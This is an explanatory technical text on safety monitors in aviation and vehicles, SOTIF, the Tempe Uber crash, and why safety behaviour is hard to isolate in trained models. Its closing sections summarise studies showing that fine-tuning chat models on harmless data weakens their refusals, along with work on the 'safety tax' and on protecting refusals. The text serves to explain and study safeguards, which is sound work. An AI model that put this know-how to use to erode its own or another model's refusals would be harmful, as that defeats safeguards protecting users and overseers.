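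### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance because some of the evidence for safety comes from checks during flight. The main standard is F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which the American standards body ASTM wrote mainly for drones. It applies to any "complex function" that developers have not built by accepted aviation methods, such as a neural network or a part from the car industry.

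The standard distinguishes the limit the aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor steps in. The gap between them must be large enough to allow for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. On the warehouse vehicle, the limit is contact with a person, and the threshold is 1.33 metres at a speed of 1.5 metres per second.

Operators may use the system only in conditions where at least one monitor can detect trouble and at least one recovery function can deal with it. For example, if a drone's monitor works day and night but its emergency landing relies on a daylight camera, the drone may fly only by day.

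ASTM also recommends preventing "chattering", or rapid switching between the planner and the monitor. If the monitor brakes the vehicle at 1.33 metres and hands control back as soon as the calculation allows, the planner accelerates, the monitor brakes again, and the vehicle jerks down the aisle. The monitor can prevent this by handing back control only when there is much more clear space than the calculation requires.

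Run-time assurance appeals to developers mainly because they can improve the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. However, the standard warns that run-time assurance is no substitute for a well-designed complex function.

The approach still requires strict development work, but for a smaller part of the system. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the standard's revision, explain that the monitor, the switch and the recovery function need the assurance level that the complex function's task would require. If a steering error could cause a catastrophe, all three must meet Level A, the strictest. Littlewood and Rushby report that aircraft guidelines accept a Level C controller with a Level A monitor for a Level A task.

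One application that Nagarajan and colleagues describe is a cargo drone from the German Aerospace Center. If the drone leaves its permitted area, the monitor ends the flight so that it does not fly over people. Another application is a design for a light aircraft with an autopilot that continues to learn in flight. A monitor and a conventional recovery function protect against the autopilot's mistakes, and the pilot can switch the autopilot off as a further backup.

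Learned controllers have also flown a full-size fighter, the X-62A (a modified F-16), in tests by the US Air Force and the research agency DARPA between December 2022 and September 2023. Safety pilots on board could take over. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of software over 21 flights, which would have been impossible if it had needed to establish each version's safety through service experience alone.

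### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) protects fighter pilots who lose consciousness, become disoriented or concentrate too hard on a target. ASTM uses this type of system as an example of run-time assurance in which the complex function is the pilot. Pilots are licensed, but nobody can prove that they will always react to the approaching ground.

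The system uses the aircraft's GPS position to compare its predicted path with a digital terrain map. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*, the system starts the recovery "at the last instant". It rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up, and returns control once the path is clear.

Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an intact aircraft into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, puts the totals at 12 saves and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes one of the pilots, a trainee who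 had passed out under high g-forces.

The laboratory also says that the system can prevent 98 percent of such F-16 deaths. The saves alone cannot confirm this figure, because they exclude accidents that the system failed to prevent. They are still strong evidence that the system works, since an unconscious pilot a few seconds from impact has hardly any other chance of survival.

Auto GCAS has been on the F-35 since 2019. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS…* reports plans to install it on the Navy's Super Hornets and Growlers, and NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports plans to install it on Israel's F-16s.

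The task suits a monitor unusually well because the ground does not move, the aircraft can nearly always climb away from it, and the system can locate it without interpreting camera images. Avoiding a new mast that is missing from the terrain database would be much harder.

### Monitors around learned components

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 suggests similar designs for industrial systems that contain AI. One is a back-up function without AI, which can be as simple as switching off the power. Another is a supervision function that keeps the learned component's commands within a safe range.

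The Bureau of Indian Standards text warns that a fixed limit on the output is usually unsuitable for a machine that cannot respond instantly. For example, a speed of 2 metres per second is safe in an empty aisle but not 1 metre from a person. If the limits are too tight, the component just imitates the limiter and provides no benefit. A vehicle limited to 0.5 metres per second everywhere would be safe, but a learned planner could hardly improve its delivery rate.

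*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) applies the split from the example of the electric car's torque program to a learned component. If the monitor is sufficiently independent, it takes over the integrity level that the hazard analysis assigned to the learned component.

In October 2026, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin published *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, which gives measured results for a learned component that works alongside a conventional safety system. Hydrogen-fuelled ships take on fuel through pipes that may leak into a closed room. An emergency shutdown closes the valves when the hydrogen concentration reaches about 4 percent in air, the level at which it can burn. Because the shutdown is expensive, the learned component estimates the size of a leak and forecasts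 how the gas will spread, which gives operators a chance to act earlier.

On data from hydrogen releases in a test channel, the component's estimate of the leak rate was off by an average of 0.052 grams per second. Its average error in predicting the concentration was nearly twice the sensors' own margin of error. Estimates this accurate are useful for a warning but would be a weak basis for a shutdown, so Flehmig and colleagues keep the shutdown separate. The component only advises operators and does not control any valves. It uses the same sensor readings as the shutdown, so a sensor that reads too low could delay both the warning and the shutdown.

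### Machines that cannot simply stop

A monitor turns a wrong action into the loss of a function, as Littlewood and Rushby point out. In the warehouse, the result is a missed delivery. On a motorway, braking to a standstill in the fast lane may cause the crash it was meant to avoid. The car's recovery function has to find a gap in the traffic, change lanes and stop on the hard shoulder. This requires much of the perception and planning that made the original controller hard to prove.

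Such a fallback can be difficult to provide. The Boeing 777's secondary controller can fly the whole aircraft, and confidence in it came from decades of service. A company that builds a new kind of machine has no such controller.

The recovery action itself can also be dangerous. In May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, stalled several times in succession. A monitor checking the aircraft's data connections for faults treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible and therefore as a sign of a fault. The roll rates were real, but the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby note that the monitor did what its designers had specified. The designers had chosen a poor indicator of a fault and a response too drastic for a false alarm.

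### Monitors that need the same perception

The vehicle's monitor can be simple because a laser scanner measures distance directly. If the monitor instead relied on the navigation software's neural network to recognise people in camera images, both could miss the same person. The navigation software fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours. Suppose one in ten of these failures happens because the network does not recognise someone. The monitor would miss all of those, at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. That is 40 times the limit for the whole vehicle, and proving the monitor's logic correct would not reduce it.

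In a warehouse, engineers can avoid the problem by making the vehicle stop for any obstacle. This is much harder on a road. A car travelling at 30 metres per second needs about 79 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared after a half-second delay. At that distance the monitor would have to distinguish a person from a plastic bag, because braking hard for every bag would endanger the traffic behind. That recognition usually requires a learned component.

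TR 5469 permits monitors that use AI, but developers have to consider whether such a monitor is independent enough of the main system. Using different sensors and training data probably helps, but the benefit is hard to calculate. Littlewood and Rushby's bound does not apply here because it requires a monitor that could plausibly be perfect, and an image-recognition network is almost certain to make some mistakes.

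### Needless interventions

Suppose the vehicle's monitor stops it needlessly once an hour and prevents a collision once in 10,000 hours. The staff see 10,000 needless stops for every useful one. A manager who lowers the threshold from 1.33 metres to 1 metre gets more deliveries the same week, and at 4,000 working hours a year, an accident may not happen for years.

The designers of Auto GCAS therefore made avoiding unnecessary activations a requirement. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the US Air Force's fighters, says the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. A system that took over during ordinary low flying would interfere with missions, and pilots would want to switch it off. ASTM similarly recommends that designers specify an acceptable rate of false alarms.

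Attempts to suppress false alarms can disable a monitor when it is needed. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty. Other tanks held plenty of fuel, but the computer that controlled fuel transfer could not send its commands to the pumps. An independent device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its output unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the likely reason was to avoid false alarms, since the fuel computers had better data. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier and would probably cause few false alarms.

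Uber made a similar choice with its self-driving test cars. In March 2018 one of them struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted automatic braking while its own software was driving. Concerned about false alarms, it had also programmed the software to wait one second after detecting an emergency before braking hard. The car travelled about 18 metres in that second. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the inattention of the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor.

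Engineers can often reduce interventions by improving the controller without changing the monitor's threshold. If the warehouse vehicle's planner accounts for that threshold, the vehicle can start slowing 2 metres from a person and pass at walking pace without triggering the monitor's brake. This loses less time than an emergency stop, so the developers can justify the change on performance grounds alone.

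## When poor performance is itself the hazard

A car can hit a pedestrian even though no part has broken and the software does exactly what its programmers specified, because the camera and software may not be good enough to pick out a dark coat at night. ISO 26262 deals with faults that make a system depart from its intended function, on the assumption that the intended function is safe, so it does not cover this case. ISO (2022) published a separate standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) to fill the gap.

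The standard applies to road vehicle functions that rely on complex sensors and software to interpret the vehicle's surroundings, from emergency braking to fully automated driving. It is not meant for airbags or stability control, for which manufacturers already have trusted methods. ISO has listed it for revision since October 2025.

### Hazards without faults

ISO 21448 calls the cause of such a hazard a functional insufficiency. It can be an insufficiency of specification, meaning the developers specified the wrong thing or left something out, as when they mounted the warehouse vehicle's scanner at waist height and forgot about workers who kneel. A performance insufficiency is a limit of the technology, such as a sensor's range or a processor's speed, that can contribute to hazardous behaviour. The scanner would have one if it were at the right height but could not detect the faint reflection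 from black overalls.

A performance insufficiency leads to danger only when a specific circumstance, called a triggering condition, sets off the dangerous reaction. One example is a worker in black overalls stepping into the aisle. ISO gives the example of a car on a highway whose emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes hard. The performance insufficiency is the system's inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever makes the sign look like a vehicle at that moment.

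ISO accepts that engineers could classify these insufficiencies as systematic faults, but treats them separately because they need different remedies. A programmer can correct a wrong line of code, but a detector that misses one person in 100 has no such line to correct. Developers can improve the detector, restrict where the vehicle drives or add other protection, and then they have to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They judge it against an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum number of accidents per million kilometres, which they set using traffic statistics.

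This makes safety harder to separate from performance. Developers normally use accuracy figures to show how well a detector does its task, but if a vehicle relies on the detector to stop for people, those figures belong in a safety requirement. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) uses the term "safety-related performance requirements" for performance requirements whose violation can cause or contribute to a hazard. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian braking system, lists its limits on missed pedestrians under "performance requirements", next to its limit on false detections.

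### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. It covers only road vehicles, but the same sorting works in a warehouse:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A worker in a bright vest stands in a well-lit aisle, and the vehicle stops | A worker in black overalls stands in a dim aisle, and trials have shown that the vehicle may not stop |
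| Unknown | Nobody has considered a helium balloon drifting past the sensor, but it makes no difference | Nobody has considered a worker carrying a large mirror, and the vehicle does not stop |

*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes the goal as reducing the number of hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown. The company can move the dim aisle to the "not hazardous" column by installing lights, retraining the detector or keeping the vehicle out. Someone has to think of the mirror or come across it before the company can deal with it.

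Simulation can speed up the search. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a tool that generates simulated layouts with features such as blocked views, clutter and narrow passages. If a layout makes the navigation software break a safety limit, the tool flags the layout as an unknown and hazardous scenario.

Searching for unknown scenarios cannot prove that none remain. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), developers must show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios meets their acceptance criteria, and must keep monitoring vehicles after they go on sale. The evidence comes partly from long tests, which have the same limits as tests for rare failures.

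### One threshold for two requirements

Suppose the warehouse hangs plastic strips in its doorways to keep out the cold. The laser scanner detects them as an obstacle, so the vehicle stops at every door. The company replaces the scanner with a camera and a learned detector that scores each object from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a person. The vehicle brakes if the score is above a threshold. As before, ten people an hour step into its path, or 80 in an eight-hour shift.

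| Threshold | People missed | People missed per shift | False stops per hour | False stops per shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5% | 4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 1% | 0.8 | 2 | 16 |

At the lower threshold, the vehicle brakes for people it can barely detect, but also for coats on hooks and reflections on the floor. Each false stop loses one delivery if it lasts a minute and a half, so the lower threshold reduces the rate from about 40 deliveries an hour to 38.

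Suppose the company requires the detector to miss at most 1 percent of people and the vehicle to make at least 39 deliveries an hour. A threshold of 0.4 meets only the safety requirement, and a threshold of 0.8 meets only the performance requirement. There may be no threshold in between that meets both. In the earlier examples, developers could put the route planner and the stop function in separate programs and tune the planner freely. Here the threshold affects both the miss rate and the delivery rate, so anyone who raises it to gain deliveries is changing the safety function.

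False stops can also cause harm, as in the example for Fowler's equation, where sudden braking threw loads onto bystanders. Both requirements would then concern safety, so the company could not resolve the conflict just by accepting fewer deliveries.

Developers also need a limit on each type of error, because a detector that rejects every detection never causes a false stop but misses every car. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied detectors that find cars in laser scans. They chose thresholds that kept the share of wrong detections below a limit, then applied the same thresholds in other conditions. When they counted each scan as separate evidence, some thresholds chosen at short range exceeded the limit at long range, and some chosen in clear weather exceeded it in rain. The thresholds that stayed within the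 limit rejected most of the correct detections.

Successive scans from one drive are very similar, so counting them separately overstates the amount of evidence. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, neither of their two public datasets was large enough to show whether a threshold met any of the limits. A threshold chosen in the warehouse's bright aisles would therefore need a separate test in the dim ones, with recordings from many separate trips.

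### How a second sensor or a lower speed helps

Even at the lower threshold, the detector misses someone about every ten hours. Even if most people step out of the way, this is far too often for a vehicle that is allowed to hit a person only once in 4 million hours.

Suppose the company adds a thermal camera that also misses 5 percent of people and causes 0.1 false stops an hour, and the vehicle brakes if either camera detects someone. If the cameras miss people independently, the pair misses only 0.25 percent of people and causes 0.2 false stops an hour. Both figures are lower than those for the single camera with its lower threshold. But if 1 percent of people are behind a pallet that hides them from both cameras, the pair misses about 1.2 percent. It still causes far fewer false stops than that single camera, but it doesn't miss fewer people.

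Driving more slowly gives the detector more time. Suppose it can recognise people from 3 metres away and processes ten images a second. At 1.5 metres per second, the vehicle needs 1.05 metres to stop, so the detector processes about 13 images before the vehicle must brake. At 1 metre per second, the stopping distance is 0.53 metres and the detector processes about 24 images. The software can then wait until a person appears in several images, which filters out brief reflections without raising the threshold. Pai's example system, which warns pilots when their aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign on the ground, bases each decision on 12 images.

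If the vehicle moves through the plastic strips so slowly that its soft bumper cannot injure anyone, failing to detect a person there causes no harm. Detection accuracy in the doorway is then a performance requirement again, rather than a safety requirement.

The company can also use different thresholds for different responses. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) cites a proposed limit of one false emergency braking in 10,000 hours for automatic trains. The paper would allow many more false soundings of the horn, because these do not hold up traffic, though they may annoy people who live nearby. The warehouse vehicle could similarly slow down at a score of 0.4 and brake fully only at 0.8. If the detector gave a person a score of 0.5, the vehicle would slow down, and the detector would have more time to recognise them.

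### The Tempe crash

The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe shows how several decisions about false alarms and recognition can combine. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data. Uber's driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. It first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 71 kilometres per hour.

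| Seconds before impact | What the system took Herzberg for | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Not moving, or along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
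| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using Herzberg's earlier positions to predict her path, so it never detected that she was walking steadily across the road. The designers had also not provided for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. In the terms of ISO 21448, which was published later, the unstable classification was a performance insufficiency, the missing provision was an insufficiency of specification, and a person pushing a bicycle across the road at that spot was the triggering condition.

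Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators said they had encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and their training covered such encounters. So this was a known hazardous scenario, and Uber relied on the person behind the wheel to deal with it.

The one-second braking delay, meant to avoid false alarms, began 1.2 seconds before impact. The software was designed to brake hard after the delay only if this could still prevent the collision. By then it was too late, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 63 kilometres per hour.

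Uber had also limited how quickly the car's deceleration could increase, to 5 metres per second squared per second. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that this limit mattered as much as the delay. If the car had started braking at once but kept to the limit, it would have hit Herzberg at about 56 kilometres per hour. With the limit of 20 that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 37.

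Uber had disabled Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, a monitor independent of Uber's own controller, for a different reason. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 16 kilometres per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse. Closed-course tests by the British organisation Thatcham Research also found that the Volvo could avoid a dummy pushing a bicycle or slow down considerably before hitting it.

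After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and kept Volvo's system on. It also removed the delay and changed the software to retain an object's past path and allow for people crossing anywhere. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. However, it was now testing at up to 40 kilometres per hour instead of 72, on a loop about a mile long. This fits the warehouse calculation, in which a lower speed eases the conflict, but does not show that the car could have operated without the delay at the old speed.

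### Recalls for needless braking and missed vehicles

In May 2026 Hyundai decided to recall 421,078 Tucson and Santa Cruz vehicles in the United States because their collision avoidance system could brake too early. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026), which Hyundai submitted to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, attributes the problem to camera software that was "conservatively tuned" to detect an impending crash. Hyundai had received 376 reports about the system. In four of them, another vehicle had hit the Hyundai from behind, allegedly causing four injuries.

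Hyundai first proposed a service campaign in March 2026, then decided on a safety recall in May after feedback from the regulator. The remedy is new software, tuned to brake closer to the moment when drivers expect it. Hyundai's filing does not estimate how many crashes the early braking prevented, or how often the new software might brake too late. The four crashes show that needless braking can be a hazard, but not that the new setting is safer overall.

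Rivian had the opposite problem with its Highway Assist system. It recalled vehicles after the system misclassified a slow vehicle and the driver failed to keep control, according to Parashuraman and Singh Pardesi's *Rivian Recalling 24,000 US Vehicles Over Highway Assist Software Defect* (2025). The remedy changes how the software classifies objects in extremely rare circumstances, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V585* (2025). Rivian knew of no injuries.

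Changing a threshold does not help when a system assigns high confidence to a wrong decision. A third filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), concerns Avride's automated driving system, which could make inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence". NHTSA had opened an investigation in May 2026 after 21 incidents.

### Whether perception has a dividing line

The companies in these cases may have drawn the line between safety and performance in the wrong place. Uber could have treated someone crossing away from a crosswalk as a hazard and required its software to recognise that person in time to stop. At 72 kilometres per hour, with a half-second delay and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 39 metres to stop. It had detected Herzberg at 107 metres. In Uber's later simulation, software from September 2018 recognised her at 88 metres and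 braked in time. Uber could therefore probably have met the requirement within months, and it could have kept its cars off public roads at that speed until they met it.

Others may doubt that anyone can draw such a line for perception, because the same error can be harmless in one situation and deadly in another. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) ranks errors by how hard a car would have to brake or steer because of them. In one recorded scene, a detector missed a vehicle ahead for 38 images. Avoiding the vehicle by braking alone would have required a deceleration of 10 metres per second squared, the maximum on the scale, but a gentle lane change would also have worked. A false detection on the opposite side of the road required no steering. The paper concludes that no single score can establish that an error is critical to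 safety.

Developers also cannot describe in advance every way a person might look to a camera. The technical report TR 5469 (Bureau of Indian Standards edition) lists the lack of a prior specification among the problems of verifying AI. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that functional safety standards already mix performance with safety.

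The Tempe crash fits the first explanation better, because Uber could name the hazard and correct the design with ordinary engineering. The Hyundai recall is harder to explain that way, because braking too early or too late can injure someone, so any change to the tuning affects safety. Engineers can still sort the requirements by their consequences, since a needless stop on an empty road only annoys the driver. But they cannot give the tuning that prevents such stops to a team working under ordinary quality management, because the same tuning determines whether the car brakes for a pedestrian.

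## Why safety behaviour is hard to isolate inside a trained model

The developers of the warehouse vehicle can change the threshold of its learned detector and measure the result, but they have much less control over what the detector has learned. If a programmer writes a rule that the vehicle must brake for kneeling workers, a tester can find the rule in the code and check it on its own. To teach a learned detector to recognise kneeling workers, developers add pictures of them to the training data and train it again. This can also change how the detector responds to other things, so the developers then have to check what else has changed.

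### Training data in place of a specification

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are on the training data. According to TR 5469 (Bureau of Indian Standards edition), the choice of data and loss formula takes the place of a written specification. The requirements are only implicit in the data, so nobody can trace a behaviour back to a statement that requires it. An assessor may find 500 pictures of kneeling workers, but no statement of the distance or lighting at which the vehicle has to recognise one.

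A model cannot learn what is missing from its training data, and it probably learns what is there, but not always perfectly. Including pictures of kneeling workers therefore does not guarantee the safety behaviour. If someone has labelled some of those workers as boxes, the model may learn to mistake kneeling workers for boxes.

In ordinary software, engineers usually design the protective measures for different risks so that they don't interfere with one another. They can then test, for example, the measure that limits speed on bends separately from the one that stops for people. The technical report warns that this does not carry over to training data. When developers add data to reduce one risk, they cannot be sure what effect it will have, or test that effect separately for each risk. The new data can also weaken the protection against other risks.

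Testing also becomes less efficient. An ordinary program is partly structured like the problem it solves, so a tester can concentrate on the code that handles a particular case. Most models trained on data have no part dedicated to a particular case.

### How shared weights connect different risks

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, numbers that multiply the signals passing through it. Most weights affect many decisions. A toy detector with only two weights, *a* and *b*, is enough to show the consequences. It calculates

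score = *a* × height + *b* × brightness,

with height and brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, and the vehicle brakes at a score of 0.4 or more. At first *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.3. The vehicle brakes for everyone, but also for dark shelf posts, and the sudden braking throws loads onto bystanders. To remove this risk, the developers add pictures of posts labelled "not a person", and training lowers *a* to 0.35.

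| Object | Height | Brightness | Score with *a* = 0.4 | Score with *a* = 0.35 | Score with *a* = 0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark shelf post | 1 | 0 | 0.40, brakes | 0.35, drives on | 0.38, drives on |
| Standing worker in black overalls | 1 | 0.1 | 0.43, brakes | 0.38, drives on | 0.41, brakes |
| Kneeling worker in a bright vest | 0.4 | 1 | 0.46, brakes | 0.44, brakes | 0.45, brakes |

The vehicle now ignores the posts, but it also ignores the worker in black overalls, although nobody changed any data about overalls. The last column shows that a weight of 0.38 satisfies both aims. But the developers will only know whether training has found such a value if they test the vehicle with the overalls again. A real detector has millions of weights, so they cannot work out the side effects on paper.

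Training also weights each situation by its share of the data. If 200 of 100,000 pictures show people in black overalls, those pictures carry 0.2 percent of the weight in the average loss. A change that lowers the loss on every other picture by 0.001 reduces the average even if it raises the loss on each overalls picture by 0.49. Developers can give the overalls pictures more weight, but this reduces the relative weight of all the other pictures.

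For small changes, a formula describes the side effect. Let *L*(A) be the average loss on pictures of risk A, and *L*(B) the average loss on pictures of risk B. A training step that reduces *L*(B) changes *L*(A) by approximately

−η ∇*L*(A) · ∇*L*(B).

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and ∇ is the gradient, a list of how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. If similar changes to the weights reduce both risks, the product of the gradients is positive and the step reduces both losses. If opposite changes are needed, reducing one loss increases the other. A step that reduces one loss is certain to leave the other unchanged only if the two risks depend on entirely different weights, as they would in two separate models.

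### Which assumptions of the car standard machine learning broke

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examined how well the first edition of the car standard fitted learned components. The standard assumed that developers could fully specify what a component does and check each stage of the design against that specification. A training set breaks this assumption because it is always incomplete. Some functions, such as recognising pedestrians, may even be impossible to specify completely. Developers can still write partial rules, such as rejecting any "pedestrian" taller than nine feet.

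The standard also assumed that a system consists of stable components, each with its own task. Some developers had already trained a single network to turn camera images directly into steering commands. Such a network may develop internal parts that recognise lanes or cars, but those parts can change arbitrarily when developers retrain the network on slightly different data. Salay and colleagues therefore recommended that the standard allow machine learning only inside individual components, with ordinary code connecting them.

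Salay and colleagues reviewed the 34 techniques that the standard listed for developing software units. About 40 percent did not apply to learned components at all. For example, a rule against using one variable name for two purposes makes no sense for a network, which has no named variables. Testing with extreme input values still works, because the tester does not need to know what is inside the component. They suggested that the standard define the required techniques by their purpose, such as making the software clear to reviewers.

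Some of these gaps have since narrowed. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault. TR 5469 has an annex on how the software part of IEC 61508 applies to AI. TR 5469 also describes how to check training and test data against the hazard analysis, much as Salay and colleagues had asked.

In *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021) still considered a formal specification of learned models generally infeasible. They found that methods for explaining a network's decisions mainly helped designers improve the network and did little to support a safety assessment. The design that Salay and colleagues advised against has since become commonplace with chat models, in which a single network writes code, answers medical questions and decides which requests to refuse.

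### Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals

Some of the best measurements of how training for one purpose affects behaviour trained for another also come from chat models. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud. Other companies then often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples to improve it at a particular task.

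Qi and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), tested how fine-tuning on harmless data affects refusals. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass over widely used datasets of ordinary instructions and answers. They gave each model a set of harmful requests before and after this training, and used GPT-4 to judge the responses.

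| Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmful responses before | Harmful responses after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

Refusals weakened in all five cases, and consistently more for some types of request, including fraud, than for others. A company that tested only one type could badly misjudge how much refusals had weakened overall.

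Qi and colleagues then added examples of refusals to the Alpaca data for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The rate of harmful responses fell from 31.8 percent to 21.8 percent with 250 examples, 19.7 percent with 500 and 22.1 percent with 1,000. All three rates were still far above the original 5.5 percent, and going from 500 to 1,000 examples brought no further improvement. This fits the warning in TR 5469 that developers cannot be sure of the effect of data they add to reduce a particular risk.

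Newer models show the same effect. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, substantially weakened their refusals, though less than training on harmful data did.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. An earlier study concluded that well-meaning users were unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident when fine-tuning for a specific task. *DataRx* (2026) disputes this after tests on three models. Higher learning rates generally made the models more accurate at their new tasks, but also much more likely to comply with harmful requests. A developer who chose the learning rate by task accuracy alone would therefore weaken the model's safety without noticing, much like the warehouse manager who raises the vehicle's speed to make more deliveries.

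Researchers are still working out why such different abilities affect each other. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) proposes that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that directs harmful requests to a refusal. This would explain why refusals are fragile and why developers can restore them. If the proposal is right, refusals have something like a location in the network, but ordinary training can still disrupt the mechanism there.

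### What safety training costs

The side effects also run in the other direction. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the "safety tax" as the reasoning performance that a model loses through safety training. If *J*(before) and *J*(after) are its average reasoning scores, then

safety tax = *J*(before) − *J*(after),

or zero if the score does not fall. A model that solved 70 percent of a set of problems before safety training and 65 percent afterwards would have paid a tax of five points.

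The term "safety tax" comes from *Safety Tax* (2025), which tested models trained to reason at length before answering. Reasoning training had made them less safe. Further training on safety examples restored the refusals but lowered accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. Examples of immediate refusals improved safety more than SafeChain, another safety dataset, but also reduced reasoning accuracy more.

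*RefusalGuard* compares methods that protect refusals during fine-tuning. One test used harmful fine-tuning data, which made it harder than the mathematics test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 72.5 percent on GSM8K after ordinary fine-tuning, and 70, 68 and 63.5 percent with three protective methods, the last being RefusalGuard itself. On general instructions, it scored 80.2 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 77, 75 and 74 percent with the protective methods. These differences are large enough to matter to a company choosing between methods, but they do not measure the loss from the original model.

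*Safety Tax* calls the trade-off seemingly unavoidable, but only for a model that learns reasoning first and safety afterwards. Other training procedures may reduce the trade-off. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) mentions a study in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and reasoning. It also mentions a method called RPSA, which during safety training freezes the weights most important for reasoning. The method in *SAVeR²* is meant to avoid the trade-off altogether by selecting safety examples of moderate difficulty and using several automatically checked rewards. As in the toy detector, a conflict during training does not prove that no weights could satisfy both aims.

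### How closely safety scores follow general ability

If safety and ability are so closely connected, a model might become safer just by becoming more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this by comparing 26 chat models. They combined each model's results on 12 general benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, into the single score that best captured the differences between models. This score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. They then measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by this score. A correlation of 100 percent means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −100 percent means the reverse order.

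| Benchmark | A high score means that the model | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
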